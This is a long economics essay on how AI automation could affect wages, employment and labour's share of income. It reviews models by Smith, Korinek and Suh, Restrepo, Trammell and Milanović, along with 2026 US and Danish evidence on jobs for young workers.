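Pay also has to settle at a level where employers want to hire everyone looking for work and people are willing to take the jobs. That level depends on how much machines save and how plentiful capital is. It falls if firms automate for a 2 percent saving while capital is scarce, but rises if machines are very cheap and capital is plentiful, even if labour's share of income shrinks.

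Finally, workers have to be able to move to new jobs about as fast as machines displace them. In the substantial scenario, about 4 million of the jobs held by America's roughly 100 million cognitive workers disappear by 2030. That is fewer than 100,000 a month, compared with about 1.5 million Americans who leave a job and become unemployed in a normal month. The labour market has handled changes of that size before. In the extreme scenario, about 22 million jobs disappear, or more than half a million a month, and most of the people who lose them would have to start again in a different kind of work.

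If these conditions hold and firms can sell what they produce, nearly everyone who wants a job can have one, even if labour's share falls below 60 percent. In the extreme scenario, the share could stay near 45 percent long after the unemployed had found new jobs.

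## Would anyone be hired if machines could do every task?

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, AI cannot do half of all human tasks. Under full automation, machines can do every task that people can do, including physical work. David Ricardo considered something close to this in 1821 and concluded that nobody would want workers. But his theory of foreign trade, published four years earlier, suggests the opposite, and some economists now use it to argue that firms would keep hiring people even if machines were better at everything.

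### Why an employer might hire the worse worker

The theory is about comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things you could do with your time. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of an investor who types faster than any secretary. The investor hires a secretary anyway, because he can't make deals while he is typing. The secretary has a job only because the investor's time is limited.

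Smith argues that machine time will be limited too. Suppose an hour of it can earn $2,000 in electrical engineering or $1,000 in a clinic, where a human doctor's hour is worth $200. An hour of the machine's time there is worth five times the doctor's, but its owner would earn $1,000 less per hour by moving it from engineering to the clinic, so the doctor still treats the patients.

This works as long as there is enough $2,000 engineering to keep the machines busy. If companies build many more machines, the best-paid work runs out and an hour of machine time rents for less. A machine can do an hour of the doctor's work in a fifth of an hour, so the clinic will pay her at most a fifth of the machine's hourly rent.

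| Rent for an hour of machine time | Cost of replacing an hour of the doctor's work | Most the clinic would pay her |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 |

The value of her work to patients limits her pay until machine time falls below $1,000, when the machine's cost becomes the limit. She can find a job in every row, but under a minimum wage of $15 no clinic could legally hire her once machine time cost less than $75. The last row assumes that her pay is the clinic's only cost of employing her. If supervising her and correcting her mistakes cost more than $2 an hour, the clinic would not want her at any wage.

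Many of Smith's readers objected that computing will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society will pay more for the best uses of AI, so using it for anything else always means giving up something valuable. He is right that a low price in dollars proves little, because machines also make the things the doctor buys. If machines did everything for a tenth of the price, her pay and her bills would both fall by nine-tenths. She would be worse off if machines improved faster at medicine than at producing what she needs, or if she spent much of her pay on things machines can't make, such as land.

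So far, prices have fallen very unevenly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Rent and food prices have not fallen nearly as fast. If AI prices kept falling 13-fold a year, machine time that cost $500 would cost about $3 after two years, though nobody knows whether prices in medicine would follow.

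Machine time is still scarce compared with human time. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. Running day and night, those copies would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people on a 40-hour week, while the world has more than 3 billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of copies of smaller, more efficient models.

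### A job that doesn't pay for food

Comparative advantage applied to horses too. In the early 1980s, the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief expected people's role in production to shrink as the horse's had when farmers bought tractors. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took up the comparison in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), quoting the economic historian Gregory Clark. According to Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, decades after railways and steam engines had taken over some of their work. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over most of the rest. In a passage reproduced in Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans*, Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

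Comparative advantage suggests that people could find a job at some wage, but not that they could live on it. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that the chance of wages falling too low to live on is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

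Angry Bear, an economics blog, objects to the comparison with horses because horses could not learn to drive tractors. People can learn new skills, though the blog doubts that everyone can learn the ones employers want. This difference matters less under full automation, since machines could do the new jobs too. A stronger objection is that horses had no say in what happened to them. Their owners decided how many to breed, whereas people can vote to tax machines or limit their use, and can own machines themselves.

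Smith accepts that what happened to horses could happen to people under some conditions. He thinks horses were replaced because they needed urban land and human care, which people could use more profitably in other ways. Comparative advantage protects workers if AI is limited by something only it uses, such as computer chips, but not if the limit is energy or land, because the owners of AI could then outbid everyone else for what people need to live. He mentions that cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

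Smith thinks chips are the more likely limit, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. He also thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he republished the essay in 2026, he presented it as an argument for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. So even in the best-known optimistic account, good jobs under full automation depend on something limiting the number of machines.

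### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines start with the tasks that need the least computing and move up the list. Buyers can't easily replace one task with another, so the tasks left to people are weak links, like those in the house example.

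Suppose there are $K$ machines per worker, that machines can do a share $\Phi$ of all tasks, and that a machine does as much as a person on any task within its reach. If tasks are fairly hard to replace with one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's formulas for output per worker $Y$ and the wage $w$ become

$$Y = \frac{1}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2} \qquad w = (1-\Phi)^2\,Y^2$$

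The table uses invented numbers, with ten machines for every worker throughout. It shows output and wages relative to what a worker would produce without machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 65% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 38% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

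At first, automation moves plentiful machines into work that scarce people used to do, and wages rise almost fivefold. After about 70 percent of tasks are automated, people crowd into the shrinking set that remains, and wages fall. At 91 percent, each human task has as many people as each automated task has machines. By then wages have collapsed, although there are still tasks that only people can do. Any further automation pushes some people into jobs that machines can do, where they earn what a machine earns. Beyond 91 percent, the two formulas no longer apply, and output and wages stay where they are.

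More machines would raise wages again, so Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment. If machines can never do some tasks, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment. With their numbers, the stock of machines can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year indefinitely, much as in the past century. Wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse.

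If there is a hardest human task and machines learn to do it, wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 5 years and within 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. With their starting values, the final wage works out to about 64 percent below today's, in an economy growing by 18 percent a year. They also simulated a burst of automation that leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse there too but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

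Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years and labor lost its scarcity value after 25, even though machines could never do some tasks. Faster invention improves the outlook because it raises what both people and machines can produce.

Everyone in this model has a job at every stage, because pay adjusts until firms hire them all. Employment can fall in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that a person keeps as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. Near full automation, the total paid to workers can shrink because fewer jobs remain, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. The job losses would therefore show up in the employment rate but not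 in the average wage.

### Paid what the computer would cost

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies the economy after the transition to AGI, when computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work. Hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary, since people would miss them but the economy could keep growing without more of them.

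Restrepo shows that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If only people grew food, for example, the supply of food would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would become profitable to use machines for farming as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee that people keep any essential jobs to themselves, because Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialise. When a small country trades with a huge one, the huge one can make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

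The cost of computing sets wages in the same way. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes $\alpha$ units of computing, and one more unit of computing adds $A$ to output, that person's hourly wage is

$$w = A \times \alpha$$

If machines could do every task, people would still be hired, and their wages would equal the cost of the computing power needed to do their work. People in supplementary jobs that firms had not automated would earn less than that, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs. Wages would stay above zero but stop growing, while output would grow as fast as computing power, so labour's share of income would tend to zero.

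How soon that happens depends on how much computing power there is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about $10^{21}$. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If AGI had arrived with only those computers to run on, labour would have kept nearly all income under this formula. If computing power doubled every year from that level, it would match human brainpower after 16 to 23 years, and labour's share of income could then be at most half.

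Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they could earn their old wages, so firms outside must pay at least that on average. But "before" in this proof means an economy with no computing at all. In the table of ten machines per worker, the wage under full automation also equals the wage without machines, yet it is almost 80 percent below the peak. Workers today earn far more than they could with no machines, so their wages could fall a long way without contradicting the theorem. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof also fails if land or energy is scarce, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

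The transition to full automation may be smooth or uneven, depending on what limits it. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages keep rising. If the limit is AI's abilities, firms automate each task as soon as a machine can do it. People with a skill that machines can't yet copy may then earn large premiums, and lose them suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks.

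Some objections to Restrepo reject his premise of full automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human work would still be needed if even one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces, and that this checking will limit growth. Either could be true for a long time. Both are reasons to doubt that full automation will arrive, but neither would protect workers if it did.

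### Things people want from other people

Restrepo's limit on wages applies only where a machine can replace the person. A robot might play a concert perfectly, but some of the audience came to hear a human. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough work for people, such as the work of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell reports that the economist Daniel Susskind also thinks people might prefer human teachers and artists, and might feel obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Susskind thinks both feelings could weaken as AI improves.

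In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects that if AI makes everyone richer, spending and jobs will shift toward what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. When farming became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

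He also thinks this demand is hard to satisfy, because people value having what others can't have. In an experiment with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others couldn't buy it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. These results show that AI makes a thing feel less exclusive. They are weaker evidence about nurses or teachers, whom people don't usually hire for exclusivity.

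Philip Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how little liking for human work it would take to keep the labour share high. Let $K$ be the machine-made goods each person has and $L$ the human-made ones, and suppose their value to a person is

$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can be worth up to 10 in total, and human-made goods only up to 1. But the number of machines grows while the number of people doesn't, and each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last. If labor $L$ stays at 1, the share of income people spend on human work rises from 12 percent when the number of machines $K$ is 2 to 52 percent when $K$ is 5 and 99 percent when $K$ is 10.

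Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, mainly because machines will keep inventing new products that people want. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and telephones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. In the United States, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because rivals created other drinks, even though the company could restrict its supply as it pleased.

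People's time is also limited, so an hour at a human concert is an hour not spent on what machines offer. If what machines offer is good enough, people would not go to the concert even if it were free. Trammell expects passengers to choose driverless taxis over human drivers for similar reasons. Spending may also go to other things that stay scarce, such as minerals, beaches and patented goods, and to contests such as wars and lawsuits, in which each side wants more machines than the other.

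Imas replies that he is asking only where spending and jobs go in rich countries as goods become cheap. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but not to zero, and points to how much today's billionaires spend on handmade things and other people's attention. In a comment on the essay, Trammell answers that the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to future spending because there will be new things to buy.

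The historical evidence can't settle this question, because until now nurses, teachers and drivers have mostly done things that machines could not. Chess is one of the few exceptions. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but people still prefer to watch humans. Chess supports few jobs, though, because a few players can entertain millions. Care work employs many more people because one nurse can look after only a few patients, but it is also where a machine's skill would matter most. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and most parents probably would not.

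Trammell's conclusion is also less bad for employment than it sounds. If output per worker rose 20-fold while labour's share fell from 60 to 5 percent, the average wage would still rise by two-thirds. Everyone could have a job in that economy, even if the owners of machines received 95 percent of its income. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar work. If machines did everything else, these sectors would have to more than triple their workforce to employ all 164 million people who now have jobs. The sectors' customers would also need money to spend, and under full automation most of the money would belong to the machines' owners.

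## What has AI done to employment and labour's share of income so far?

Nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced employment across a whole economy. The best evidence of harm is for Americans in their early twenties in jobs such as software development and customer service, and economists disagree about how much of that harm is due to AI. Labour's share of income is at a record low in the United States, but most of its fall came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

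### American jobs in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut its estimate of job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 for September, and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October. One month's figure means little, because the survey can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 122,000. But job growth had been slow all year, averaging 71,000 a month, and 47,000 over the last three months (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*).

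A few years ago, job growth that slow would probably have raised unemployment. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that it is now enough to keep unemployment steady, because net immigration is close to zero. An economy with few new job seekers needs few new jobs, so slow job growth alone is not evidence that AI is replacing workers.

The shrinking labour force is even weaker evidence. Rainey reports that it lost a million people in a year, but monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that the whole fall, from 171.5 million to 170.5 million, happened between December 2025 and January 2026. The bureau adopts new population estimates in January, and these probably explain most of the fall. The labour force dipped during the summer but was back at 170.5 million in November.

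Job growth has been very uneven across industries. The table compares October 2025 with October 2026, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from before the latest revisions, which lowered the total by 78,000.

| US industry | Change in jobs | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | +519,000 | +2.2% |
| Professional and business services | +269,000 | +1.2% |
| Construction | +124,000 | +1.5% |
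| Manufacturing | +78,000 | +0.6% |
| Government | −58,000 | −0.2% |
| Finance and property | −99,000 | −1.1% |
| Information (media, software, telecoms) | −119,000 | −4.2% |
| All industries | +885,000 | +0.6% |

Health care and social assistance, which includes home care and child care, supplied 59 percent of job growth. Starting the count a month earlier raises that share to 76 percent, because it then includes the 153,000 jobs the government cut in October 2025. *AI, work and the next downturn* (AI, Work and the Economy, 2026), a web page that argues AI is already displacing workers, puts the share at 107 percent for the two years to August 2026, which means that all other employers together cut jobs. An ageing population needs more care whatever happens to AI, so these figures mostly show how weak job growth was elsewhere.

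The industries that lost jobs include some where AI ought to be useful. Insurers account for 90,000 of the jobs lost in finance, and software publishers and data-processing firms together cut about 50,000. Telecoms companies cut another 35,000, but they have been shrinking for decades. Law firms, whose work is largely reading and writing, added 23,000 jobs.

Few experienced office workers were unemployed. In October the unemployment rate was 2.1 percent for managers and professionals and 3.7 percent for office support staff, compared with 5.5 percent for service workers such as cooks and cleaners. The rates are based on people's last job, so they leave out graduates who have never had one.

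### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. Their data come from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026.

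Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings produced with help from the AI model GPT-4. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so the data show no general loss of jobs.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11 percent from its 2022 level in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose 10 percent in the other three. That left employment in the most exposed groups 19 percent below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

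Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed. Dial telephones similarly kept young women from getting jobs as operators. Those women found other work, but nobody yet knows whether today's graduates will.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly ask Claude to do tasks, but not in those where they mostly ask for help. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where people used AI for help.

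The gap is small compared with total employment. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, and none of the missing workers found a job elsewhere, the loss would be at most 1.2 percent of the jobs in the sample.

### Is it AI, or something else?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in the occupations that AI affects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth.

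| Adjusting for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 |
| How much people in it work from home | 15.2 |
| The share of its workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education explains about half of it. After all three adjustments, the margin of error for the gap includes zero.

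It isn't clear which figure is more accurate. Most exposed jobs need a degree, so if firms were hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, adjusting for education would rightly remove that effect. But if AI is good at what people learn at college, the same adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may be better at replacing written knowledge than knowledge people pick up through experience, which would explain why it hurts new graduates and not their managers.

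A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap like this. Many people enter exposed occupations straight from college and need to be hired that year, while older workers can stay in the jobs they have. In 2026, American employers are laying off few people but also hiring few, which is hard on anyone who doesn't yet have a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that age group is small and its figures are volatile.

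The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out, which partly answers the objection that it reflects past over-hiring. By November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly their position before the pandemic, so what followed was more than a correction. Still, the two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic, so they may differ in ways unrelated to AI.

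Comparing workers of the same age accounts for ageing, because a shortage of 23-year-olds would affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The main estimates don't adjust for immigration, however. Recent immigrants more often work in building, cleaning and kitchens, which are less exposed to AI, so high immigration up to 2024 could have widened the gap by adding workers to those jobs. The gap should have narrowed when immigration fell sharply after that, but it grew from 15 to 19 percent. That suggests something other than immigration widened the gap, though the study didn't test it.

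The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, the same economists trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

Other American studies have mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker (2026), who found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, and Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to language models, while unemployment changed little or not at all as a result of exposure. It also cites Dominski and Lee (2025), who used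 the national household survey and found lower employment and higher unemployment where exposure increased.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure different things. If firms stop hiring beginners, an occupation's unemployment rate won't necessarily rise, because graduates who never got a first job aren't counted in any occupation.

### Denmark

Exposure ratings estimate what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone there uses it. To measure actual use, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Their late-2024 survey got answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and they linked these answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

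Danish workers and firms had taken up chatbots quickly, and most employers in these occupations had promoted them in some way. Where employers did nothing to promote them, about 40 percent of workers had still used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and offered training, 93 percent of workers had used one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day.

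Humlum and Vestergaard then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT. Users' pay and hours didn't change relative to non-users' afterwards, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large time savings. It also held in software and marketing, where pay is flexible, and for teachers, whose unions negotiate pay centrally.

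This comparison controls for interest rates, immigration and past over-hiring, because users and non-users in the same occupation face the same economic conditions in the same month. But it would also miss any effect of AI that is shared by the whole occupation. If every law firm paid juniors less because AI had made them easier to replace, users and non-users would lose equally and the study would find no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard think an occupation-wide effect is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings held steady at 20 percent.

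Humlum and Vestergaard also checked whether the American pattern among young workers appears in Denmark. Employment of people early in their careers did fall in exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the best evidence that something other than AI is reducing hiring of young people. It isn't conclusive, because firms might stop hiring beginners in expectation of AI they have not yet adopted, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge would hide an effect.

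The Danish records also end in December 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the American gap grew by about a quarter after July 2025.

Jobs changed more than pay did. About 85 percent of Danish chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had entirely new tasks, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, such as checking what AI had written or deciding how their workplace should use it. About 17 percent of users reported new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent where it did not.

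Users were also slightly more likely to have changed occupation, mostly into IT support and office work. The pay of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' pay, though people usually change occupation for better pay. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a study by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in which firms reported widespread use of generative AI but little effect on their employment or productivity.

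### The falling labour share

In the productivity statistics, labour's share of output was 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 53.0 percent in the third, each a record low at the time. Employees' pay was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026.

Small quarterly changes in labour's share are unreliable because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for early 2026, which the Bureau later cut to 53.7. The Bureau first published 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but it must have raised that figure since, because it calls the third quarter's 53.0 the lowest on record.

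Labour's share of income was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. An index in AI, Work and the Economy implies a share of about 56.5 percent for 2017, so the share has fallen roughly 3.5 points since then.

AI can explain only a little of the fall in labour's share since 2017. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people used AI for 1.4 percent of their tasks in mid-2026. In the simplest task model, if AI had replaced a person in all those tasks, labour's share would have fallen by 1.4 percent, or 0.8 percentage points. The true effect is presumably smaller, because people often use AI to help with work they still do. The calculation is rough, but AI's effect would have to be four times the 0.8-point estimate to explain the whole fall.

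Older kinds of automation, such as robots and office software, could explain more. But labour's share rose slightly in the other rich countries that Autor and Kausik studied, which have the same machines, so technology can't be the whole explanation.

Market power may explain part of the fall in labour's share of income. A firm with few competitors can set its prices further above its costs, and the extra income goes to its owners even if no machine has replaced a worker. This effect is hard to separate from that of automation because the firms that dominate their markets are often the ones that automate most.

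Weaker unions are another possible reason labour's share fell, and they fit Bivens and Zipperer's argument that employers' bargaining power holds wages down. But labour's share barely changed between 1983 and 2000, while union membership fell from about 20 percent of American employees to about 13 percent. The decline of unions could still have mattered later, if workers without them were less able to claim a share of the gains when productivity rose.

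Part of the recent drop in labour's share may be a delayed effect of the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that output per hour fell when firms hired in a rush in 2022. Since then, firms have raised output while adding few people. Hourly pay after inflation fell slightly in the year to mid-2026. Labour's share usually falls when output per hour grows and real pay doesn't, but it could recover if pay catches up.

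A boom in data centres can also lower labour's measured share of income without owners gaining at workers' expense. Gross domestic income includes the wear and tear of equipment, and computer chips wear out or go out of date much faster than buildings. Suppose total income is 100 and wear and tear is 15. If workers get 60 percent of the remaining 85, their pay is 51 percent of the total. If wear and tear rises to 18 and workers still get 60 percent of the rest, their pay falls to 49.2 percent.

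Productivity growth is the best available check on whether a burst of automation is under way. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, close to the average since 1947. This is evidence against a large effect of AI so far, though "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little, could still be cutting labour's share.

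### How economists read the evidence

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) explains why employment has held up by distinguishing tasks from jobs. It quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Patients are getting older and need more scans, and radiologists also check patients' histories, judge what is urgent and take responsibility for the report.

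This explains the past ten years well, but it is less reassuring about jobs that consist mostly of tasks AI can do. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, believes about ten people using AI could now do most of the work that about 35 did when he ran the council (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior staff member there in the 1990s, which was mainly analysis and drafting. He thinks it could not do the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

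Furman thinks people are protected by the kind of work they do, not by seniority. The National Economic Council, also in the White House, hires similar young people, but they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions, so he considers most of them safer than some senior economists at his old council. If he is right, measures of exposure that treat everyone in an occupation alike will be wrong about who is at risk. He thinks the danger is real in "certain pockets of the labor market", citing the Stanford study, and worries about people who learn a profession by doing its junior work.

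In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. They want incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

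Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, organised the letter a month before he and his colleagues reported no widespread displacement. The letter is consistent with their finding because it concerns the next ten years, while their payroll data cover the last four. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment is 4.0 percent, but the period his forecast covers does not end until 2030.

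## Who would buy the output if few people earned wages?

American firms had no general trouble selling their output in 2026, although labour's share of income was at or near a record low. A much larger fall in wages could reduce sales, because workers are also customers. In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanović gives two arguments, one from Marx and one from mainstream economics, that capitalism could not survive in a wholly automated economy.

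### Milanović's two arguments

In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost. Machines and materials only pass on the value that went into making them. If $c$ is the capital a firm spends on machines and materials, $v$ the capital it spends on wages and $s$ the surplus value, then the rate of profit is

$$\frac{s}{c+v}$$

Suppose workers always produce twice the value of their wages, so that $s$ equals $v$.

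| Spent on machines and materials | Spent on wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

With no workers, the rate of profit is zero and nobody has a reason to invest. Each firm gains by mechanising before its rivals, but once all of them have done it, the rate of profit is lower for everyone. Marx called this the tendency of the rate of profit to fall.

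Milanović admits that this fits badly with the high profits people expect from AI. He answers that automation may also increase demand for things people do better than machines, such as nursing, sport, good cooking and the best teaching. Suppose the firm in the last row shares an economy with one that spends 20 on machines and 80 on wages. In Marx's theory, competition gives both firms the same rate of profit. Their combined surplus value is 81 on a capital of 200, so each earns 40.5, although the automated firm's workers produced a surplus of only 1.

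In the simpler, mainstream version, if nobody earns wages, it is unclear who could buy what the machines make, so sales and profits collapse. Milanović says that in both versions capitalism needs either a growing labour-intensive sector or a massive redistribution of income to people who don't work. He expects the labour-intensive sector to grow, much as Imas does.

The Marxist version persuades only people who accept that human labour alone creates surplus value. A firm without workers makes a profit in the ordinary sense if it sells its output for more than it costs to run and replace its machines. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if firms adopt only machines that cut their costs, and real wages don't rise, the general rate of profit can't fall. The mainstream version doesn't rely on a theory of value.

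### Can production be its own market?

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in books of 1901 and 1905 that capitalism does not depend on consumers. In his view, when a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the firm's demand for coal, iron and other machines replaces the worker's demand for bread, so total demand could grow while total consumption fell. He thought gluts happened only when industries grew out of proportion to one another, for example when mines produced more iron than other firms had planned to use.

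He took the idea to an extreme, arguing that if machines replaced every worker but one, that worker could keep them all running, and the machines would produce goods for the capitalists and more machines. If the capitalists chose to consume less, industry could use its coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the mines were empty.

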